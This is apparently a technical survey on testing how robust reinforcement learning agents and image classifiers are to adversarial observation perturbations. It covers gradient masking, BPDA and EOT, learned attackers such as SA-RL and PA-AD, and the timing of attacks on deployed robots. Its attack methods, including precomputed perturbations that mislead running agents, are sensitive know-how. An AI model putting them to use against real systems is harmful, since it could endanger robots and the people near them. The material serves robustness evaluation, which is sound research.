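AutoAttack is still the usual standard for image classifiers. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Researchers also cut it down to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, shortens the runs from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites work in which classifiers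 looked more robust than they were because the gradients through random image-cleaning steps were flawed.

A tester can apply AutoAttack to a policy with discrete actions by treating the clean action as the correct label. The result is the share of decisions that an attacker can flip, not the loss of return. The classification losses don't apply to a policy with continuous actions, but the tester can build a similar set of attacks by running Auto-PGD with MAD and with a critic loss, then adding a random search on the same losses.

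The full suite takes too much computation to run inside every episode. It uses up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per observation, or up to 95 million iterations and 250 million queries for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. Running it on 500 saved observations takes at most 950,000 iterations and 2.5 million queries.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied gradient masking caused by a defence's own design, which they called obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences for image classifiers that had no proof of robustness and had been accepted by a leading conference that year, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

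They found three causes, which they named shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients. All three can occur in policies.

**Rounded observations.** A gradient shatters when part of the computation has no useful derivative. Suppose a robot rounds a distance reading to the nearest 0.1 before its policy sees it. The true reading is 0.52, so the policy receives 0.5, but the robot would brake unnecessarily if the policy received 0.6. Moving the reading slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't move. Yet a budget of 0.04 is enough to raise the reading to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and makes the robot brake.

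Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack computes the policy's output with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. In the example, this stand-in has a derivative of 1, so PGD raises the reading and finds the harmful input. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack often needs more steps. The attack must also use the stand-in only for the gradient. When they used it for the output too, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely, because it was optimising against a different network.

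Some policies add noise to their observations or internal values, and smoothed policies average their output over many noisy copies of the observation. Each computed gradient then depends on the noise drawn for it. If a gradient entry has a true value of 0.1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a single sample has the correct sign only 63% of the time. Averaging 25 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.06, and the sign is then correct 95% of the time.

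Averaging gradients over the policy's random noise is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker may know how the policy draws its noise, but not the values it will draw, so the search has to use fresh samples. If the policy's only randomness is in sampling its action, the attack needs no averaging when the loss uses the action probabilities, which are the same on every pass. It does need averaging if the loss uses a single sampled action, because that action can vary between passes.

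**Long recurrent memory.** The gradient through a long computation is a product of many factors, so it may shrink or grow out of control. If each update of a policy's memory multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the gradient for an observation from 100 steps ago is about 0.00003 times its original size. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient is almost 14,000 times its original size, and it describes the loss accurately only for tiny changes to the observation. A step-by-step attack mostly avoids this problem because it changes only the current observation, which passes through one memory update before it affects the action. The problem is serious when an attack changes an early observation to influence much later actions.

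Athalye and colleagues found such gradients in defences that clean an image with a long optimisation loop before classifying it. They used reparameterisation to avoid computing gradients through the loop. The attack writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces only images the loop would leave unchanged, and searches over z. This method applies directly to a policy that cleans its observations, as long as h(z) stays within ε of the true observation. Recurrent memory has no equally neat substitute. One possible adaptation is to optimise the memory state directly to find a harmful one, then search for permitted observations that lead to it.

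Training can also produce masking without any special component. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) trained an image classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The classifier correctly labeled 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images altered by FGSM at that budget, but none of those altered by PGD. The loss rose sharply close to each image and then fell again, so a single large step in the gradient's direction went past the peak and usually left the image correctly classified.

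### Checks and what they detect

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The table adapts them to policies and adds a check on the number of steps.

| Check | What should happen | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the number of steps from 10 to 50 or 100 | The attack gets stronger or stays the same | The search overshoots or returns its last point instead of its best |
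| Compare PGD with FGSM at the same ε | PGD does at least as much damage | PGD is stuck at a local peak, or its steps are too small to cross the box |
| Raise ε in stages | The return falls or stays the same | The search can't use the extra budget |
| Set a very large ε | The return drops to its floor | The gradient carries no information, or the loss doesn't target harmful actions |
| Try many random points in the box | They reveal nothing that PGD missed | The gradient is zero, noisy or misleading |
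| Transfer perturbations from another policy | They do less damage than PGD | The policy hides its gradients but shares the other policy's weakness |

As Gomes points out, an attacker with a very large ε can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so an image classifier's accuracy on attacked images should reach zero. A policy may still collect some reward whatever it sees. A tester can find a useful reference by playing whole episodes in which the policy receives only grey frames. If pixels range from 0 to 1, PGD with an ε of 0.5 can turn any observation into the grey frame, so it should reduce reward at least as much. A policy that ignores its observations will show no drop in reward, but this doesn't mean that its gradients are masked.

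Checks based on the return can fail for reasons unrelated to masking. Zhang and colleagues attacked an SA-PPO agent in Hopper that scored 3,523 without an attack. Random noise lowered the score to 3,080, while a gradient attack on the value of the altered observation left it at 3,666. The Robust Sarsa attack, which also follows gradients through the policy, reduced the same agent's score to 1,403. The gradients were evidently usable, and the first gradient attack had the wrong loss, even though its result looks like masking by the table.

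Comparing losses on saved observations helps separate the two explanations. If random search finds higher losses than PGD does, the problem is in the optimiser or the gradients. If PGD reaches the higher loss but random noise lowers the return more, the problem is the choice of loss. The same comparison would help explain why FGSM did more damage than PGD to the LunarLander agent in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark.

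Sampling error also complicates the checks. Nie and colleagues tested an A3C agent trained for robustness in RoadRunner. It scored 29,920 with perturbations of up to three grey levels and 31,545 with perturbations of up to five. The worst-case return can't be higher at five, because the larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one. Each score has a reported uncertainty of about 1,500, which is enough to explain the difference.

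A check is also uninformative if the policy can't fail it. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust SA-DQN agents, and the scores barely changed. In Pong and Freeway, certificates guaranteed that no permitted perturbation could change any action, so more steps could not have lowered the scores. The test was more informative in RoadRunner, where certificates covered only 47.5% of the actions and the score stayed at about 44,700. They did not report a 50-step attack on the SA-DQN version trained with PGD. That version had no certified actions, and its Freeway score had already dropped from 33.9 to 23.7 under ten steps.

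If a gradient-free attack does slightly better than PGD, the network isn't necessarily masking its gradients. Croce and Hein's random search reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.6%, while each version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.6%. PGD with 50 restarts had reduced it to 89.6% in the public contest, so much of the gap probably came from running Auto-PGD from too few starting points.

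*Geometry Is Not Robustness* found that the average loss curves of the search looked much alike for adversarially trained networks whose accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the label changed separated the networks better. The experiments used one small architecture on pictures of clothing, but they are a good reason not to treat a smooth loss curve that flattens as proof that the search succeeded.

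### Passing the checks is not enough

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of warning signs might not catch every case of masking. Many later papers nevertheless took a clean result as sufficient evidence that their defences did not depend on it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a counterexample.

They chose Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without the noise, using adversarial training in both cases, and attacked them with ten-step PGD and five restarts. At a budget of 4/255, the results for one version were:

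| Network | Ordinary PGD | PGD averaging 25 gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 50.9% | – |
| With noise | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost ten points of accuracy, but with averaged gradients, the noisy network does six points worse than the network without noise. The ordinary attack probably passed the checks because its gradients, though noisy, were still useful. PGD could beat FGSM and random search while falling well short of the best attack. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, and note that even this may miss some cases.

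Gomes's results include a similar case without deliberate noise. A defence called Feature Scatter had 67.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 67.0% under a gradient-free attack, and unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Three of the checks therefore gave little reason for suspicion, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%. The one clear sign of a problem was that doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD by only six points, while most of the other published defences lost 25 points or more.

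The safest response is to design an attack for the particular policy. The tester lists every component between the raw observation and the action, checks whether a useful gradient passes through each one, and replaces or averages the gradient where it doesn't. A policy that rounds its inputs and adds noise needs BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise.

### Evidence from trained agents

There is little direct evidence of gradient masking in reinforcement learning agents. Several results are consistent with it, but none shows a policy withstanding ordinary PGD and then failing under an attack with repaired gradients, which would be decisive.

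*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defends agents by rounding each observed value to the nearest of a few learned levels, four for Atari pixels and 8 or 16 for robot states. The paper presents the lack of a derivative as an advantage of such defences because it makes them harder to circumvent. In Freeway, ten-step PGD with a budget of three grey levels reduced an undefended DQN agent's score from 33.9 to 0, but the defended agent still scored 32.9.

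Part of that protection is real. If pixel values were spread evenly and the four levels equally spaced, only about 7% of pixels would lie within three grey levels of a rounding boundary, and the attacker could not affect the rest. But each pixel pushed across a boundary would jump by about 85 grey levels, so an attack that changed the right ones might still do considerable damage.

Other results suggest that the attack's gradients were still of some use. At ten grey levels, PGD reduced the defended agent's score in Pong to −20.3, close to the minimum. In Walker2d, the defended agent's robustness score, which averages normalised returns over several budgets, was 88.9 under random noise, 65.4 under an attack like MAD and 50.9 under an attack on the critic. During training, Luu and colleagues pass gradients through the rounding as if it did nothing, as BPDA does. If their attack did the same,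 it was already a reasonable test. But they describe it only as ten-step PGD, so it may not have, and the defence may have been weaker than the scores indicate.

*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) reports large robustness gains from training that directly penalises input gradients. Such training could make a policy smoother, or it could only flatten the gradient near each observation and leave harmful inputs a little farther away. All four attacks in the test (FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, and MAD) depend on gradients, so the results don't show which happened.

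Sun, Liu and colleagues used a diffusion model to protect a Freeway agent, and PGD was barely more effective against it with a much larger budget. This is one of the warning signs, and it is consistent with the flawed gradients that *Auto-ART* reports for image-cleaning defences.

The clearest measured failure of gradients in reinforcement learning involves a critic rather than a policy. Zhang and colleagues warn that a critic attack fails if the critic's gradients are obfuscated, and their Hopper results with and without the Robust Sarsa penalty show this failure. Both attacks used the same policies and budget, so the harmful observations existed in both cases, but the unpenalised critic's gradients did not lead to them.

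## Attacks that plan over a whole episode

The losses described so far score a perturbation by its effect on a single decision. An attacker that plans over a whole episode needs a loss that accounts for later attacks, and researchers have mostly obtained one by training the attacker.

### Two flips and a ledge

For example, a delivery robot might earn a total reward of 120 if nobody interferes. At a junction it normally chooses the main road, but the attacker's budget is large enough to flip this decision in two ways. Flip A sends the robot on a detour, which reduces the reward by 5. Flip B sends it along a ledge, which reduces the reward by only 1 if the attacker then leaves the robot alone. One more flip on the ledge makes the robot fall, which reduces the reward by another 100. Further flips on the main road or the detour do no harm.

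| Choice at the junction | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Main road (no flip) | 120 | 120 |
| Detour (flip A) | 115 | 115 |
| Ledge (flip B) | 119 | 19 |

A critic trained on unattacked episodes learns the values in the middle column. An attack that minimises this critic's estimate picks flip A, which leaves the robot with 115. A planner picks flip B and then flips again on the ledge, which leaves the robot with 19.

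More PGD steps or restarts would not help the first attack, because flip A has the lowest value in the middle column. The critic's estimates are also exactly right for a robot that nobody attacks again. The same attack would push the robot off the ledge if the robot got there, but it always sends the robot down the detour first.

### The value under continued attack

The right-hand column follows from the equation for the worst-case return of a fixed policy, which Zhang and colleagues derived in 2020. It helps to write it in two parts:

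Q\*(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ]

V\*(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s if the best possible attacker perturbs every later observation. V\*(s) is the worst-case return from s onwards. An ordinary critic satisfies the first line with the unattacked value V in place of V\*.

In the example, with γ = 1, the attacker on the ledge can choose between returns of 119 and 19, so V\* there is 19. Flip B at the junction therefore has a Q\* of 19, compared with 115 for flip A and 120 for no flip, so the minimum in the second line selects flip B.

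That second line describes a single-step search in each state for the observation in the box that minimises a weighted sum of Q\*-values. PGD already does this when it attacks through a critic. If a tester had Q\*, ordinary PGD on this sum would be an optimal attack, as long as it found the minimum in every state. It would not have to look ahead, because Q\* already accounts for the future. The loss, rather than the use of gradients, therefore makes step-by-step attacks shortsighted.

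Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, connected gradient attacks to attackers that learn. If the policy is deterministic, the attacker's value for showing the false observation ŝ in state s is −Q(s, π(ŝ)), where Q is the policy's value under continued attack. They train an attacker network by following the gradient of this Q back through the policy to the observation, and from there to the attacker's weights. The chain of derivatives from Q to the observation is the same as in a critic attack, except that the critic here estimates returns under attack. They describe the earlier gradient attacks as first-order approximations of an optimal attack because those attacks rely on the unperturbed policy or its Q-values.

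Computing V\* exactly is practical only for small problems. Zhang and colleagues proved that the equation is a contraction, so one can start from arbitrary values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold. But each pass must cover every state and every permitted observation, and it requires the transition probabilities. For an Atari policy, even an attacker who can change each pixel of the newest frame by only one grey level has 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ observations to choose from, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

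A tester could approximate Q\* by alternately attacking the policy using the current critic and training a new critic on the attacked episodes. In the example, the new critic should assign flip B a value of 19, because the old attack pushes the robot off whenever it is on the ledge. But the old attack always chooses flip A, so its episodes never include the ledge. The attacker therefore sometimes has to try flip B, even though it looks like the weaker choice. Reinforcement learning algorithms include this kind of exploration, so they are a natural way to train an attacker.

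### A trap for an agent without a neural network

A follow-up by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, uses a gridworld to show that a planning attacker doesn't need a fragile network. The agent moves between the cells of a small grid. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while each visit to a trap gives −1 and the game continues. The agent follows a table of the best action for each cell, so it has no weights or gradient. The attacker may report the cell directly above, below, left or right of the true one.

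Without an attack, the agent walks to the target and earns 1. The researchers then solved the attacker's problem on the same grid, giving the attacker +1 for each trap and −1 for the target. This attacker sends the agent into a trap again and again, so the game never ends. The paper gives the agent's reward as −∞, which must be the undiscounted total. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, even losing 1 at every step forever would total only −10.

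A shift of one cell can do this much damage because the right action in one cell may be disastrous in the next. Suppose that moving up is correct in the cell to the agent's left but leads into a trap from the agent's own cell. If the attacker reports the left cell as the agent's position, the agent moves up into the trap, even though the table contains the best action for the reported cell. Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, as opposed to a weakness of the function approximator, such as a large change in a network's output caused by a tiny change in its input.

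Making the policy smoother can't remove the intrinsic weakness, because an agent that took the same action in every pair of neighbouring cells would take the same action everywhere on the grid and could never turn a corner. Memory is more useful. The researchers gave the agent access to its past observations and used an existing solver to compute a policy against this particular attacker. The resulting controller had eight internal states and earned close to the full reward, though a new attacker trained against it might still trap it.

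### SA-RL, an attacker that learns from rewards

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues replace the exact solution with a second neural network, the attacker, and train it by reinforcement learning. Later papers call this method SA-RL. It collects experience as follows:

1. The attacker network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. Clipping brings s + Δ to within ε of s.
3. The policy acts on the clipped observation, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
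4. The attacker stores s, Δ, −r and s′.

After each batch, a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the attacker's weights to make the more damaging changes more likely. The policy under attack stays fixed and is part of the attacker's environment, so SA-RL doesn't require access to the policy's weights or gradients. It does require running the policy for millions of steps and recording its rewards, which usually requires a simulator.

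The method's main weakness is that the attacker must output one number for every input the policy receives. That is 11 numbers for Hopper, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for an Atari agent that sees four frames. The more numbers the attacker has to choose, the longer it takes to learn by trial and error which combinations do harm.

### PA-AD, a trained director with a gradient search

The environment responds only to the agent's actions, so two altered images that produce the same action probabilities have the same effect on a policy without memory, however different they look. Sun, Zheng and colleagues use this to shrink the problem. Their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), learns only how the agent's behaviour should change. At each time step, a network called the director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses this change. A gradient search called the actor then looks for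 a permitted observation that produces it.

The director's output depends on the kind of policy:

- For a policy that always takes its top-ranked discrete action, the director names a target action. The actor tries to push its probability above that of every other action.
- For a policy that samples from discrete actions, the director outputs a direction d, with one number per action and a sum of zero. Positive numbers mark actions to make more likely.
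- For a policy with continuous actions, the director outputs a target action, and the actor minimises the distance between it and the policy's output.

In the second case, the actor maximises

‖π(o′) − π(o)‖ + λ · cos(π(o′) − π(o), d)

The first term favours a large change in the action probabilities, and the second favours a change in the chosen direction. The choice of λ matters little, since values from 0.2 to 5 gave similar results in two Atari games and on two simulated robots. As with MAD, the search has to start slightly away from the clean observation.

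The actor always pushes as far as the budget allows, and this does not weaken the best possible attack. If the attacker changes the action probabilities in a single state, moving them along a straight line away from their clean values, the expected return either falls all the way along the line, rises all the way, or stays constant. So if moving halfway hurts the agent, moving the full distance hurts it at least as much. Sun, Zheng and colleagues used this property to prove that at least one optimal attack lies on the outer boundary of what the budget allows. A perfect director combined with a perfect actor would therefore be an optimal attacker.

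In an Atari game with 18 actions, the director chooses among 18 targets instead of setting 28,224 numbers. Even with an untrained director, the actor changes the agent's behaviour as much as it can, so PA-AD starts about as strong as MAD, while SA-RL starts about as strong as random noise. However, PA-AD needs white-box access to the policy.

In the main experiments, the actor took only one FGSM step per observation. Because a single step is the weakest gradient search, the attack's strength must come mostly from the director's better choice of targets. PGD could carry out the director's choices more accurately, but it would need more computation per time step.

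### Results on simulated robots

The table gives average returns for undefended PPO agents over 50 episodes. MAD and RS are the step-by-step attacks introduced earlier:

| Robot | ε | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
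| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Ant keeps 31% of its return under MAD and 5% under RS, but both learned attackers reduce its return to far below zero. Zhang and colleagues report that the robot stops moving under RS and collects a small positive reward, while under SA-RL it moves away from its goal.

Planning adds less on the two smaller tasks. In Hopper and Walker2d, SA-RL lowers the return by only 158 and 250 points more than RS does, so a good critic attack already causes most of the damage that SA-RL does. PA-AD lowers the return further in both, but a tester without the time to train an attacker would still learn from RS that these agents are fragile.

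SA-RL did about 300 points more damage than PA-AD in HalfCheetah, an exception to PA-AD's lead. Each method has a proof that its ideal solution is an optimal attack. Two optimal attacks would give the same expected return, so at least one attacker in each row fell short. SA-RL missed at least 1,700 points of possible damage in Ant, and PA-AD missed at least 300 in HalfCheetah. With 50 episodes per score, both gaps are too large to be sampling error. Sun, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning on large problems usually doesn't reach the best solution, and that their one-step actor is another approximation.

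### Agents trained to resist attacks

Planning makes a bigger difference against defended agents. Zhang and colleagues also proposed ATLA, a training method that alternates between updating the agent and updating an SA-RL attacker. Their most robust version adds a memory and the kind of smoothness penalty used in SA-PPO. PA-ATLA uses PA-AD as the training attacker instead. These are the results in Ant:

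| Agent | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

A tester who used only MAD would report that the ATLA agent loses 2% of its return, but PA-AD reduces the return by 96%. The agent had also seemed robust when Zhang and colleagues tested it with six kinds of attack and hundreds of separate attackers. The lowest return they found was 3,765.

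The PA-ATLA agent holds up much better under PA-AD, but it trained against that attack. In Hopper, a PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under SA-RL. A learned attacker can become a weak test once an agent has trained against it, just as MAD is a weak test of SA-PPO. The tester needs at least one attack that was not used in training.

### Results on Atari games

The two learned attackers perform very differently on images. The table covers undefended DQN agents over 1,000 episodes, with budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001. The fourth column shows the lowest score among four step-by-step attacks: the preferred-action loss with and without momentum, minimising Q, and MAD.

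| Game | No attack | Random noise | Best step-by-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

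SA-RL barely outperforms random noise, although simple gradient attacks badly damage the same agents. It was trained for 5 million frames, the same as PA-AD, and might have improved with more training. In theory, SA-RL can find the best attack where gradient methods can miss it, but here a single FGSM step with the crudest loss was far more useful. A tester who relied on SA-RL alone would have concluded that these agents were robust.

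Agents score lowest under PA-AD in every row, though not always by much. In Seaquest, the score is 33 points lower than under the best step-by-step attack, but scores under PA-AD vary by about 840 points from episode to episode. The differences are large in Boxing, RoadRunner and Alien. A2C agents also score lowest under PA-AD in all six games tested, but the difference is small in Pong, where they score −13 under PA-AD and −11 under the preferred-action loss with momentum.

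Russo and Proutiere had suggested another way to deal with images, in which the attacker works on a few extracted features. In Pong, for example, the positions of the ball and the two bats describe the game almost completely. Using features makes the learning problem small, but someone has to know which features matter and how to turn a change in them into a permitted change in the image. Russo and Proutiere also proposed using the gradient of a step-by-step attack to guide the attacker's exploration some of the time, so that it tries promising perturbations earlier.

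Sun, Zheng and colleagues gave every gradient-based attack on robust Atari agents 30 PGD steps of ε/10. A RoadRunner agent trained with RADIAL, a method that uses guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs, scored 39,102 without an attack. At a budget of three grey levels, the preferred-action loss lowered its score to 9,808, MAD to 18,994 and PA-AD to 1,366. All three attacks had the same budget and number of gradient steps, so the difference must come from their objectives.

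Planning can't help an attacker when the agent has almost no weaknesses to exploit. An SA-DQN agent in BankHeist had certificates for more than 98% of its actions at a budget of one grey level. It scored 1,237 without an attack, and none of the attacks, including PA-AD, lowered that score by more than 4 points.

### The cost of training an attacker

A learned attacker can fail just because its training went badly. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained attackers against the undefended Walker2d agent with 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings. Only one of the 216 SA-RL attackers lowered the average return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 the agent averaged without an attack. PA-AD was easier to train. About 10% of its settings lowered the return to between 500 and 1,000 and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000, but most settings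 still did not produce the strongest attacks.

One failed attempt to train an attacker is therefore very weak evidence that a policy is robust. The PA-AD scores for the simulated robots come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, and the RS scores from the best of 30 critics. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* trains SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with both PPO and SAC, and keeps the result that is worst for the agent. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sweeps over 2,328 attackers, including the RS critics.

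The searches take a lot of computing time. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, training for 2 million steps in Walker2d took 1.92 hours for SA-RL and 1.46 hours for PA-AD. At that speed, trying all 216 SA-RL settings one after another would take about 17 days. In Ant, where PA-AD took 3.76 hours for 5 million steps, training 50 attackers one after another would take nearly 8 days. Attackers can be trained in parallel, and a trained attacker needs much less computation per time step than a long PGD search.

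A sensible order is to run PGD with several losses first, then run RS if the actions are continuous, and train attackers only if those attacks fail.

### Attackers that remember

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation based on the current state. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves successive perturbations poorly coordinated. Their attacker, AAT, is a transformer that takes the history of states, actions and earlier perturbations as input.

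AAT learns from recorded episodes in which random or gradient-based perturbations have already disturbed the policy. Two critics estimate the advantage A of each recorded perturbation, which measures how much more damage it does than is typical in that situation. The method then compresses the estimate to

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

This value stays between −1/λ and 1/λ, so a few wildly overestimated perturbations can't dominate training. The transformer learns to produce perturbations that match a given history and advantage. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it in one forward pass, without a gradient search.

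He and colleagues tested white-box attacks on four Breakout agents under an ℓ₂ budget, averaging over ten runs. The fourth row takes the lowest score from three other learned attacks:

| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 65.7 |
| Best of three other learned attacks | 6.4 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 34.3 |
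| AAT | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Three of the agents score lowest under AAT, and the DQN agent's score under AAT is practically tied for its lowest. PA-AD did less damage than plain FGSM in all four cases. In Sun, Zheng and colleagues' own test on a Breakout agent, PA-AD did more damage, with the agent averaging 44 under PA-AD and 86 under FGSM with the preferred-action loss. The two tests used different agents and norms, but the reversal is a reminder that trained copies of the same learned attack can differ a lot in strength.

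He and colleagues attribute PA-AD's weakness to its focus on the current state. Theory gives some reason to doubt this explanation. If a policy responds only to its current input, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and at least one optimal attacker depends only on the current state, including any altered frames still in the agent's stack. PA-AD's director also trains on rewards from whole episodes, so it does plan ahead. AAT's lead over PA-AD may come from easier training, or from using history to fill in information missing from a single input.

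### Agents that remember

History matters more when the agent has a memory, as the ATLA agent in Ant does. The equation for the worst-case return still applies, but the state s must then include that memory. An attacker who sees only the robot's true state may miss the best attack, so the ATLA agent's worst-case return may be even lower than 220.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues used CIVA to attack DreamerV3, an agent with memory and a learned world model, which predicts how the agent's surroundings will develop. They argue that the agent's internal state dilutes perturbations that change erratically from frame to frame, so CIVA reuses only a small set of directions throughout the episode.

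Before the attack, CIVA runs PGD against the agent's own critic on 600 frames from a clean episode. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors, reduces the 600 resulting perturbations to 32 basic patterns. During the attack, PGD adjusts only the 32 weights of these patterns instead of 12,288 pixel values. The attack then smooths the weights over time by mixing 75% of the previous frame's weights with 25% of the new ones.

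The average returns under a budget of 24 grey levels were:

| Attack | Walking task | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 19 |
| One fixed perturbation for all frames | 731 | 18 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

Variants of CIVA on the walking task help explain the result. With PGD on all pixels and the same critic, the return was 832, so restricting the search made the attack stronger. Replacing CIVA's patterns with 32 random ones left the return at 887, so the choice of patterns matters as well as their number. Smoothing makes the attack harder to notice, but the damage doesn't depend on it, since removing it lowered the return slightly, to 697.

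One variant replaced the critic with DreamerV3's prediction of the immediate reward, and the return fell only to 906. This one-step attack was much weaker than the one that used the critic's estimate of all future reward, even though that estimate assumes no further attack.

CIVA does not plan in the sense of the ledge example, because its critic learned from unattacked episodes. It still did more damage than PA-AD on both tasks, and in Pong even MAD did more damage than PA-AD. A poorly tuned director could explain this, since few training settings worked in Walker2d. The ranking is also uncertain because each score averages only five episodes. CIVA's lead over the fixed perturbation in Walker2d, 704 against 731, could easily be chance, but the gap between CIVA and PA-AD in Pong is less likely to be.

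## From white-box tests to attacks on real systems

The attackers described so far could pause the simulator while they searched and could change the policy's input directly. Most could also use the policy's weights. Someone attacking a deployed robot may have none of these advantages. Whether a white-box score predicts what happens to that robot depends on how much each advantage contributed to the damage in the tests.

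### The time between two observations

An attack on a running system has to finish between the arrival of an observation and the policy's response to it. Tekgul and Marchal measured this limit on their own hardware by subtracting the agent's response time from the interval between frames. They timed FGSM but not PGD. A PGD step costs about as much as FGSM, so dividing the limit by the FGSM time gives a rough number of PGD steps that would fit:

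| Agent | Time available | One FGSM step | PGD steps that fit | Adding a precomputed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 12 | 0.027 ms |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7 | 0.027 ms |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 25 | 0.029 ms |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 22 | 0.024 ms |

The usual ten steps would just fit within the time limit against the DQN agent in Pong, but not against the PPO agent. A more careful search with 20 steps and three restarts needs 60 gradients. Computing them one after another would take 78 ms against the DQN agent, nearly five times the limit. A newer graphics card or running the restarts in parallel would help. But these networks are small, and some current robot policies have billions of parameters, so each gradient takes far more computation.

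An attacker can avoid the problem by computing one perturbation in advance and reusing it. To find it, Tekgul and Marchal's attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and looks for a perturbation that changes the chosen action in most of the recorded states. For the DQN agent in Pong, this took 36 seconds when the perturbation could differ between the four stacked frames and 138 seconds when it had to be the same for all four.

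At ε = 0.01, these two perturbations reduced the agent's score in Pong from 21 to −21.0 and −19.8. In Freeway, they reduced a DQN agent's score from 34 to 2.1 and 4.0, while FGSM reduced it to 0. Random noise did little damage. Each score averages only ten episodes, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in TORCS, a driving simulator. Over its first 500 frames, their agent collected a reward of 571 without an attack and 6 when FGSM attacked every frame. A single perturbation, computed from the first ten frames and then reused, reduced the reward to 9, while reused random noise left it at 582.

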